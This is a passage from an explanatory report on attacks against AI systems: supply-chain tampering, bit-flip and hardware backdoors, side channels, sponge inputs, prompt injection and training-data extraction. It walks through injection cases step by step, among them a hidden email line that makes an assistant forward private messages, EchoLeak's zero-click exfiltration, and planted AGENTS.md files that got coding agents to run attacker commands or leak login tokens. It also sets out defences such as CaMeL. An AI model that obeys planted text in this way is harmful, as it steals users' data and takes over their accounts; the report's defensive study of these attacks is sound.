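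A lock file lists the exact version of each package and a hash of its contents. It would have protected anyone who had locked a clean version of LiteLLM before either attack. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age, such as three days. Both malicious LiteLLM releases disappeared within hours, so a cooldown would have avoided them. But it can also delay urgent security fixes unless the owner makes exceptions for them. Neither measure is much use against a backdoored model, because the backdoor may go unnoticed for years.

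Scanners look for known malware or suspicious instructions, so they can miss an attack they don't recognise. A model file can also pass a scan and still have a backdoor in its weights. The first user report of the March attack took 79 minutes to arrive.

An inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists a system's components and versions. It is most useful after an attack. When attackers published a malicious version of the mistralai package in May 2026, LiteLLM could quickly tell its users that it didn't use that package. An inventory for a model may also list its training data and base model, but the supplier usually writes those entries and could falsify them.

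| Check | LiteLLM in March | LiteLLM in October | Backdoored model from a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Helps if the key was out of reach | Passes | Passes |
| Provenance record | Could reveal the direct upload | Reveals the wrong source, if someone checks | Names the vendor |
| Lock file | Keeps the older, clean version | Keeps the older, clean version | Keeps the backdoored model |
| Three-day cooldown | Avoids it | Avoids it | Very unlikely to help |
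| Scan for malicious code | May catch it | May catch it | Finds nothing |
| Inventory | Shows who is affected | Shows who is affected | Shows where the model is in use |

A supplier could go further and prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the buyer would also have to provide the random numbers used in training or verify that they were generated honestly, because a supplier can plant a backdoor through them alone. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The method also requires the buyer to specify the training procedure, which a bank that hires a vendor for its expertise usually can't do.

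## How can hardware be used against a model?

An attacker can change a model's answers by flipping bits in the memory that holds its weights, or by adding a malicious circuit to the chip that runs it. Hardware can also leak a model's design or a user's questions through its power use or timing. Some inputs make the hardware do far more work than usual. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests on a few types of chip. The NCSC's 2026 framework calls for more research on hardware attacks, according to Digital Watch.

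### One flipped bit

A computer usually stores a weight as a sign, a power of 2 and a fraction:

weight = ± 2^e × 1.f

A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, e, and ten for f, the digits after the point. It stores e + 15 instead of e so that the stored exponent is never negative.

The toy fraud detector's weight on the amount is 0.5, or 2^−1, so the exponent field holds 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits changes the field to 11110, or 30, and the weight to 2^15, or 32,768. The detector then blocks even a two-cent payment. Flipping the last bit of f instead only changes the weight to about 0.5005.

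The gang would rather attack the weight for foreign merchants, which is 2. Its exponent field is 10000, and flipping the first bit leaves only zeros, so the weight becomes 0. A $600 payment abroad then scores −1 instead of 1, and the bank approves it.

A large network has billions of bits, and flipping any one of them usually does little. Rakin and colleagues' *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) used gradients to find the bits whose flips do the most damage. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) describes this search, which works on networks with integer weights. In each layer, the attacker picks the bits whose gradients suggest the most damage and records the network's loss if they flip. The attacker then makes the most damaging flip across all layers and repeats the search. Thirteen flips among 93 million bits cut one image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while 100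 random flips lowered it by less than 1%.

Language models are also vulnerable to bit flips. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an attack that cut the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3 from 67.3% to zero with three flips. In *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025), a single flip pushed Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models below random guessing. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for abnormally large weights would miss it.

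Searching for damaging bits requires the model's weights, but an attacker may be able to search a public model instead. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports finding damaging bits in language models, then flipping the same bits, without a new search, in image-reading models built on them. Those models lost at least half their accuracy.

### Rowhammer on graphics cards

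An attacker who has found a damaging bit still has to flip it, usually with Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell. Repeatedly activating one row of cells drains charge from nearby rows, and a weak cell can change its value before the chip next restores its charge.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics card (GPU) common in workstations and also available in the cloud, by repeatedly opening, or "hammering", nearby rows of memory. They had to open a row at least 12,300 times between refreshes. The card's memory has a defence that watches for overused rows, but it seems to track only 16 at a time, so they used more. Hammering each bank, a section of the memory, for about 30 hours revealed eight vulnerable bits across four banks.

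The attacker's program takes over a block of memory with a weak bit, then releases it just before the victim loads a model. In these tests, the memory manager immediately gave the block to the victim. The attacker can't choose exactly which weight lands on the weak bit, so the researchers tried up to 50 positions. When the attack flipped the first exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. Four other classifiers fell to about 0.1%, and eight attempts were usually enough.

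Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits to check the data. On these cards, it can repair one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error, and the hardware then "repairs" the wrong bit and continues running. Lin and colleagues found that turning ECC on slowed machine learning tasks by 3% to 10%. It also takes up about 6.5% of the memory.

| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per gigabyte on the A6000, ECC off | Does ECC stop it? |
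|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | A6000 | 16 | Yes |
| GPUBreach (2026) | A6000 | 45 | Yes |
| GPUThor (2026) | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | No, in tests on the A6000 |

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. This let their program read and change everything in the GPU's memory, including a language model's weights. They also altered one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. This didn't change the classifiers' weights, so comparing them with the originals would not have exposed the attack.

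In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced enough bit flips to get past error-correcting code (ECC). On an A6000 with ECC on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which crashed the GPU. They estimate that a cloud machine reset after every crash would lose 5.5 hours a day. After about four days of preparation, they also took full control of the host computer. An attacker with that much control could change any model on the machine.

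All of these attackers need to run a program on the victim's machine, but they don't need physical access. According to OSG (2026), a US research computing consortium, NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with error monitoring and an IOMMU, which restricts the parts of the host's memory that a GPU can reach. TechRadar notes that the IOMMU is turned off on most systems because it reduces performance. A customer can also rent a whole GPU to keep other customers' programs off it, but this costs more than sharing one.

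The largest models usually run on data-centre GPUs with a different type of memory, called HBM. Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor caused bit flips on the HBM cards they tested. This is reassuring but far from proof of safety, because the number of flips researchers could cause on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold between 2025 and 2026. Better evidence would require adapting the stronger methods to HBM and testing them on the cards that serve large language models.

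### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

A company that wants to run a model in a camera or a car may order a custom chip from another firm. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) shows how that firm could split a backdoor between the model and the chip. In the toy fraud detector, the model would still calculate t, which is 1 when the 37-cent trigger is present, but give it a weight of 0. A circuit on the chip would subtract 100 from the score whenever t was 1.

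Amgain and colleagues attacked image classifiers using a 3-by-3-pixel square as the trigger. In the simplest version, they changed one neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs, so that its output was positive only when the square was present. One circuit checked the sign of that output. If it was positive, a second circuit added a large amount to the score for the attacker's chosen label. A version that was harder to spot used three neurons in different layers, and the circuit acted only if all three outputs were unusually large.

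With one neuron, the attack succeeded on 100% of images containing the trigger in all four image collections. With three neurons, it succeeded on 93% to 100%. Without the malicious circuits, the altered models gave the attacker's label at most 0.6% of the time. Their accuracy on ordinary images fell by no more than about three percentage points.

Tests of the software miss the attack because the model by itself gives the right answers. Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner, searches for a small pattern that makes a model choose the wrong label. It detected none of the altered models because the trigger doesn't change the labels they choose. Even after fine-tuning, the one-neuron attack succeeded every time, and the three-neuron attack succeeded about 90% of the time or more.

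The attacker must be involved in the chip's design or manufacture, and must have the model's weights and a few ordinary images. The attack doesn't cover general-purpose GPUs. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that incidents involving AI chips haven't been widely observed.

The researchers call the circuits undetectable, which goes further than their evidence. The circuits would take up at most 0.1% of the chip's area and increase its power use by at most 3.4%, but these are estimates from chip-design software. They argue that standard hardware tests would miss the circuits, but they didn't run any. A stronger test would be to manufacture the chip and have an independent laboratory look for the circuits.

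Swarup Bhunia, a co-author, told Help Net Security that a defence could combine inspecting the finished chip with monitoring the model in use, but he didn't estimate the cost of either. An owner could also run every input on a second chip from another manufacturer and compare the answers. That should expose the false ones, but it would roughly double the hardware and energy needed, a serious drawback for a device that uses a custom chip to save power.

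### Reading a model from its power use

A side channel leaks information through the physical effects of a computation. For example, a chip's power use depends partly on the numbers it is handling, because 1s and 0s put its circuits in different states.

Suppose an attacker knows the inputs to a multiplication but not the weight. If the weight is 3, inputs of 1, 2 and 3 give 3, 6 and 9, each of which has two 1s in binary. If the weight is 5, they give 5, 10 and 15, which have two, two and four 1s. A rise in power on the last input, caused by the extra 1s, therefore suggests that the weight is 5. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker records many runs and picks the weight whose predicted power use best matches them.

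The design of a network is easier to learn than its weights. Horváth and colleagues' *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* reviews attacks that target either one and finds that they depend heavily on the hardware. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes how layers leave recognisable patterns in power and electromagnetic recordings. For example, convolution layers, which scan an image for local features, produce repeated peaks. Counting the repetitions can reveal the number of layers, although this is harder on chips that do many calculations at once. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) reports using a GPU's magnetic emissions to reconstruct the structure of networks, then using the reconstructions to build adversarial examples that transferred to the original networks.

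It is not yet feasible to steal all the weights of a realistic network this way. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. This attacker needs fewer than ten recordings to recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method. Copying an eight-layer network well enough to match its accuracy took 5,000 recordings, and for ResNet-18 even 200,000 weren't enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million.

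Rounding is one reason it is hard to recover a model's weights from hardware measurements. In the 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to 8 leaves 8. Several possible weights then produce the same total, and an attacker cannot distinguish them by measuring it. The data also varies less in deeper layers, which gives the attacker less to compare. No demonstration on a real device has recovered every layer of a trained network.

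### Leaks about the people using a model

An attacker may care more about what someone asks a model than about the model itself. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, 2025) shows that electromagnetic emissions from small devices can reveal how people use the neural networks running on them.

In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits described LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The affected GPUs didn't clear a small working memory between programs, so one user's program could read data left there by another's. The researchers used the flaw to reconstruct a chatbot's whole replies.

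Response times leak information because many services store the processed form of recent prompts. If a new prompt begins the same way as a stored one, the service skips some work and answers sooner. In 2025 Stanford researchers found seven providers that shared this store between customers, so a fast reply could show that another customer had recently sent similar text. The timings also suggested what type of neural network one of OpenAI's models uses.

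Encryption hides the words of a chatbot's reply but not the size of each packet of data. If the service sends each token as soon as the model produces it, the sizes roughly reveal the tokens' lengths. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers exploited this in an attack called Whisper Leak. They trained classifiers to recognise a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, from the sizes and timing of packets from 28 language models. For many of the models, the attack found 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms, even when there were 10,000 other conversations for each one.

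| Source of the leak | What the attacker needs | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power or electromagnetic emissions | Physical presence, to measure the device | Splitting secret numbers into random parts, or adding noise | Extra computation, and perhaps a new chip design |
| Leftover memory | A program on a shared machine | Clearing the memory after each job | Some lost speed |
| Response time | An account with the service | A separate store for each customer | Repeated work |
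| Packet sizes | A view of the victim's network traffic | Random padding, or sending tokens in groups | More data or less prompt replies |

Microsoft's researchers found that padding and grouping both made the attack less effective, but neither stopped it completely. Defences against physical side channels have received less attention than the attacks. Zhang counted 4.38 attack papers for every defence paper among those that Horváth and colleagues cite.

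### Inputs that waste time and energy

Energy-latency attacks use inputs known as sponge examples, which Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2020. The attacker needs only a way to send inputs, and does not have to be physically present, share a machine with the model or have a role in manufacturing the hardware.

Language models are good targets because their workload depends on the text. Rare words and odd spellings break into more tokens, and some requests lead to much longer answers. Many models compare every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Attacks by Shumailov and colleagues often increased energy use and delay 30-fold. One attack on Microsoft's online translator raised its response time from a thousandth of a second to six seconds.

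The effect on image classifiers was much smaller, since they do nearly the same calculations for every image. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and an attacker can choose an image that produces fewer zeros, but this can only remove that saving.

The simplest countermeasure is to limit the tokens, time or energy that each request can use, but this also cuts off some honest users with long requests. If the bank blocked payments whenever its detector reached the limit, the thief would gain nothing by slowing the detector down, but an attacker could slow it down to stop honest customers' payments.

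Models that reason at length before answering give attackers another way to waste computing power. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues hid puzzles in web pages that such models would read while answering a question. The models still answered the question but did up to 46 times as much reasoning.

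## How can planted text change what a language model or agent does?

An attacker who can place text where a language model will read it can sometimes take over the task, because only the model's training separates commands from data. An agent may then send out private files or run the attacker's program. The best models of 2026 resist most known attacks, but attackers who adapt to their target still succeed. The more dependable defences therefore limit what an agent can do.

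### One sequence of tokens

Suppose an employee of the bank has an assistant that can read and send her mail, and she asks it to summarise the morning's messages. The assistant's software builds a prompt by joining the system prompt, her request and the text of the emails. The model then calculates a probability for every possible next token:

P(next token | system prompt + request + emails)

A language model processes every token in its input with the same weights, so a sentence in a stranger's email can affect the output just as a sentence in the system prompt can.

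Developers use special tokens to mark where each part of a model's input begins and who supplied it. They also train the model to give priority to the system prompt, then to the user, and to treat everything else as information rather than instructions. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and no separate mechanism enforces them the way an operating system stops one program from writing to another's memory. Training makes the model unlikely to follow an order in an email, but how unlikely depends on the wording.

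### Direct and indirect injection

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In direct prompt injection, the user tries to override instructions from the developer or the system prompt. For example, a customer might tell a bank's chatbot to ignore its rules and promise a refund. Jailbreaks also usually come from the user.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that comes from someone other than the user, such as a web page, email, file or tool result. The user is the victim and may never see the instructions. Attackers also plant instructions in the add-on tools and skills that agents install, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

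Models resist direct attacks better than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives failure rates of 0.01% and 0.21%. The gap likely exists because an agent can't simply ignore instructions in documents. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the instructions in the installation guide.

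### An email that gives orders

The gang sends the employee an email that looks like a delivery notice. A line in white text on a white background asks for the last month of internal messages to be forwarded to the gang's address. If the attack works, it goes like this:

1. The mail tool returns the text of the new emails, including the hidden line, and the software adds it all to the prompt.
2. Instead of a summary, the model outputs a request to search for last month's internal messages.
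3. The software runs the search and adds the messages to the prompt.
4. The model outputs a request to send them to the gang's address, and the software sends them from the employee's account.
5. The model writes the summary she asked for.

The software ran each tool correctly, and the employee's account had permission for every action. Anthropic uses a similar example in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and points out that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

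Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these attacks, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Together, these let an attacker steal the private data. Removing any one of them prevents this theft, but not every other kind of harm.

| What the bank removes | What the gang can still do |
|---|---|
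| Private data: the assistant can read only a public inbox | Send messages in the employee's name, with no secrets in them |
| Untrusted text: only colleagues' emails reach the model | Nothing, unless it takes over a colleague's account |
| Ways to send data out: the assistant can only write summaries | Make the summary false or incomplete |

The last row is harder to achieve than it looks. If the assistant's reply can include a picture from the web, the employee's browser requests that picture when it displays the reply, and the picture's address can contain stolen text.

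The trifecta also describes only data theft. An agent that can delete files or make payments can do damage without reading anything private. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs found all three elements in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents, and called the flaw EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and they published their findings on 11 June.

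*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes an attack in which an outsider could steal a company's data by sending one email. The victim didn't have to open the email or click anything. They only had to ask Microsoft's Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email along with other documents. The email got past a Microsoft classifier that looks for injected instructions, and Copilot's reply got past a filter that removes suspicious links. The reply included a picture with the stolen data in its address, and the victim's browser sent the data out when it automatically loaded the picture. Microsoft allowed pictures only from approved addresses, but one of its own services was on the list and would forward the request to the attacker.

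Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products, but those attacks sent data out only when someone clicked a link. EchoLeak's main advance was that it didn't need a click.

Microsoft gave the EchoLeak flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft could do this because it controls the product around the model and could close the route that let data out. The fix did not give the model a boundary between commands and data. EchoLeak is strong evidence that a widely used assistant was open to data theft, although the demonstration came from researchers.

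### A planted file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described an AGENTS.md file that someone had planted in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. AGENTS.md is the standard name for a text file in which programmers leave instructions for coding agents, and this one was meant for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained an instruction to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the installation.

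Nobody knows how the file got there. A website may have put it there, since a site can save a file to Downloads without the user's approval. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file.

Forever tested the file with a harmless stand-in for the malicious package. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings so that every later session on the computer would also run the attacker's command, and then ran the stand-in. Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. The file's length, 13 kilobytes of dull text, helped the attack succeed. When the request to install the same package was short, Codex refused it.

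The first planted file was real, but the researchers then extended the attack in the laboratory by writing a different file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The new file contained instructions to change a setting so that the agent's traffic, including the user's login token, would go through the attacker's server. Claude Code made the change about half the time, and the researchers could use a captured token to take over the account.

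These success rates are far above those that OpenAI and Anthropic report for fixed sets of known attacks, probably because those tests put the instructions in content that an agent should treat as information, whereas a coding agent is supposed to obey an AGENTS.md file. The agents were wrong about who had written the file. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* relays Forever's view that the companies therefore have no bug to patch. This excuses the companies too easily, because they could make their agents ignore instruction files in Downloads, or ask the user before obeying a file for the first time. In the meantime, the researchers advise people not to start an agent in that folder, and to read any instruction file they didn't write.

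### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work here

Security engineers have dealt with confusion between commands and data before, in SQL, the language programs use to give commands to most databases. Suppose the bank's website looks up a merchant by pasting whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. An attacker can type text that ends the merchant's name early and adds another command, which the database will run. To prevent this, the website can use a parameterised query, which sends the command with a gap for the name and then sends the name separately. The database already has the complete command by then, so nothing in the name can become part of it.

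In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued that it is dangerous to treat the two as the same problem. It gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. A database processes commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction to enforce. Engineers can train the model to favour certain instructions, label the untrusted text or scan for attacks, but these methods add a distinction that the technology doesn't have. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully remove prompt injection.

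The article instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The article advises developers to assume that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with ordinary code. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice. David C particularly distrusts filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C also distrusts any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely.

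The argument from next-token prediction isn't a proof, because a model could learn to distinguish commands from data very reliably even though nobody built the distinction into it. The impossibility result on unwanted behaviours that Vassilev and colleagues cite gives firmer support, but it doesn't show how hard it is to find a working prompt. Some people think recent models have made this very hard. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The article also notes that OpenAI accepted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, argues that prevention is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

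### How often attacks succeed on recent models

The most widely used independent test comes from the security company Gray Swan. Contestants in its public competitions wrote injections against leading models, and Gray Swan kept about 1,800 that worked on several of them. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, and the injections are meant to cause serious harm such as data theft or unauthorised payments. The test isn't fully independent of the companies it ranks, because staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper on the competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

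The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI and the rest from Anthropic.

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. Success rates were much higher a year earlier. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in another Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

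The rates for Opus 4.5 also show that repeated attempts aren't independent. If they were, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give an attacker a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Attacks must almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. Even a low success rate can matter when an email goes to many people. If each of a thousand assistants independently had a 0.1% chance of obeying the gang's email, the chance that at least one obeyed would be 63%.

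A fixed collection of attacks also goes out of date. On an earlier version of the Gray Swan test, which Schneier quotes, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the newer version, which has more scenarios and hundreds of new attacks, the rates were 4.8% and 27.0%.

Tests are harder to pass when the attacker adapts. Anthropic reports such tests because adaptive attacks have broken published defences that did well against fixed ones. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. In some runs, probes checked each tool result for injected instructions before the model acted on it. All the results below are for models that reason before they answer.

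| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than a real attack would be. A real attacker usually can't practise on the exact task, and 200 attempts might well attract attention. That is a fair objection, but a criminal can practise on a copy of a popular coding agent, so the test conditions aren't wholly unrealistic.

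The figures for Fable 5.1 include answers from an older model, Opus 4.8. Users are exposed to both models, because Opus 4.8 answers instead when a separate classifier detects a dangerous cybersecurity request. This happened in about 64% of the requests in this test, and all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, because the classifier may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8.

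Attacks succeeded much less often when the agent operated a computer through its screen. The learning attacker succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1. In a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, 29 attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. None succeeded in Anthropic's "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second check on the actions the model requests. But the browser attacks came from tests on the older Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to auto mode, so the auto mode result is weaker evidence than the low rate against the learning attacker.

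### Deciding the plan before reading the mail

If a model can't be relied on to ignore planted text, its software can limit what obeying the text achieves. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. It says that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to send mail from the employee's account, because the stranger can't. This rule would stop the gang, but it would also stop the assistant from answering customers.

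CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is less restrictive. Suppose the employee asks her assistant to send the minutes of Monday's meeting to the address in Tom's latest email. CaMeL divides the work between two models and an ordinary program:

1. The first model reads only her request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The plan is to find Tom's latest email, extract an address from it, find the minutes and send them to that address.
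2. The program, called an interpreter, carries out the plan one step at a time.
3. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the second model. This model can return a value, such as an address, but can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may see it. Anything calculated from a labelled value inherits the label.
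5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against rules written in ordinary code.

A planted line in Tom's email can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes it never reads the email. CaMeL resembles a parameterised query, which also fixes the command before the data arrives. The line could still trick the second model into returning the gang's address, but the interpreter can use the labels to catch this. If the rule allows only people who attended the meeting to receive the minutes, the interpreter will ask the employee before sending them to anyone else.

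*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which limits the services a program can reach. A sandbox that permits outgoing mail can't stop the model from putting secrets in a plausible email, but CaMeL's rules can, because they depend on where the email's contents came from.

The protection makes the agent somewhat less capable. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, Debenedetti and colleagues found that an agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Some requests also don't fit the design. If the employee says "do whatever Tom asks in his email", the first model can't write a plan without knowing what Tom asked.

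CaMeL also leaves several weaknesses:

- Planted text can still make a summary false, because the second model has to read the text it summarises. The rules protect actions, not the accuracy of what the employee reads.
- Someone has to write the rules. Loose rules let thefts through, while strict ones produce so many requests for approval that people start to approve them without looking.
- Information can leak through which steps run. If a plan loads a web page only when a private email contains a certain word, the page's owner learns something about the email from the visit.
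- Python makes it hard to prove that no data slips past the labels, even in a restricted form. *Operationalizing CaMeL* blames features such as its handling of errors, which can change the order in which a program runs.

The labels also have to be correct. If the software treated every AGENTS.md file as the user's own instructions, the file in the Downloads folder would go straight to the model that writes the plan.

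## What can an attacker learn by querying a model?

A model's answers can reveal information that its owner meant to keep private. An attacker may be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, and can sometimes get a language model to reproduce long passages of that data. An attacker can also copy a very simple model exactly with a few queries. Nobody has done that to a large language model, but a rival can train its own model on the answers, and by 2026 the US and Chinese governments were arguing about whether that is theft.

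### Was this record in the training data?

An attacker can use membership inference to test whether a model's training data included a particular record. The result can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the record. If a clinic trained a model only on patients treated for addiction, finding that someone's record was in the data reveals that they had the treatment.

An attacker can use a model's loss on a record to guess whether the record was in the training data. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so a model is often more confident about those records than about similar ones it wasn't trained on. Suppose a fraud detector gives the correct label of one payment a probability of 98%, a loss of 0.02, and the correct label of another a probability of 70%, a loss of 0.36. An attacker using a threshold of 0.1 would guess that only the first payment was in the training data.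 The guess could easily be wrong, because some payments are easy to classify even if the model wasn't trained on them.

In 2017 Shokri and colleagues improved the test for whether a record was in a model's training data by using shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains. Because the attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, they can train a classifier to recognise how a model's outputs differ between records it was trained on and other records. On models of shopping records built with online services from Google and Amazon, the test was right 94% of the time for Google and 74% for Amazon, compared with 50% for guessing.

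Half the records in that experiment were members, which makes the figures look better than they would in many real searches. If only one candidate in 1,000 is a member and the test wrongly flags 6% of the others, the attacker gets about 60 false alarms for each member correctly flagged. Researchers have since paid more attention to how many members a test can find while keeping false alarms very rare.

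### Why many tests on language models were flawed

Membership inference is harder on language models because developers train them on an enormous amount of text and usually use most of it only a few times. In 2024, Duan and colleagues tried several attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, and most did barely better than guessing.

Other papers had reported much better results, often because they compared mismatched texts. A popular test set, WikiMIA, used old Wikipedia articles as members and articles about events after the models' training as non-members. A program could separate many of them by looking for recent dates, without querying a model. Meeus and colleagues' review of flawed tests, which Zhang cites, found that classifiers that only counted words could do well on several such collections.

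A fair test of a membership inference attack randomly splits one collection of documents before training and trains the model on only one part, so that members and non-members differ only in whether the model saw them. Hayes and colleagues did this in 2025 with models of up to a billion parameters. Their attack worked, but in realistic settings it scored a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A positive result from a single membership test is therefore weak evidence that an AI company trained on a particular document.

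### Rebuilding a record

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover the training data. In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues started with a blank image and adjusted it until a face-recognition model classified it with high confidence as a named person. In a test, the most skilled participants matched the resulting face to the right person up to 95% of the time. The attack worked partly because each category in the model was one person. The same method applied to a "cat" category would produce something vaguely like a cat, not a particular training photograph.

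Someone who can see the parameters change may be able to recover an exact record. In federated learning, each bank sends its changes to a server. Suppose a bank trains the toy fraud detector on a single fraudulent payment of $600 abroad. The weight on the amount, which is in hundreds of dollars, rises by 0.01614, and the constant rises by 0.00269. Training multiplies the same error by the amount in the first case and by 1 in the second, so the server can find the amount by division:

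0.01614 / 0.00269 = 6

If the bank trained on 1,000 payments at once, the division would give only a kind of average. Zhang similarly says that published attacks of this type often work best when an update comes from one example.

### Getting text out of a language model

Language models can reproduce some of their training text word for word. In 2021 Carlini, Tramèr and others generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and used membership inference to choose 1,800 passages that seemed likely to come from its training data. About 600 were memorised, including one person's contact details. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, using repetitive prompts that made the model stop behaving like a chatbot.

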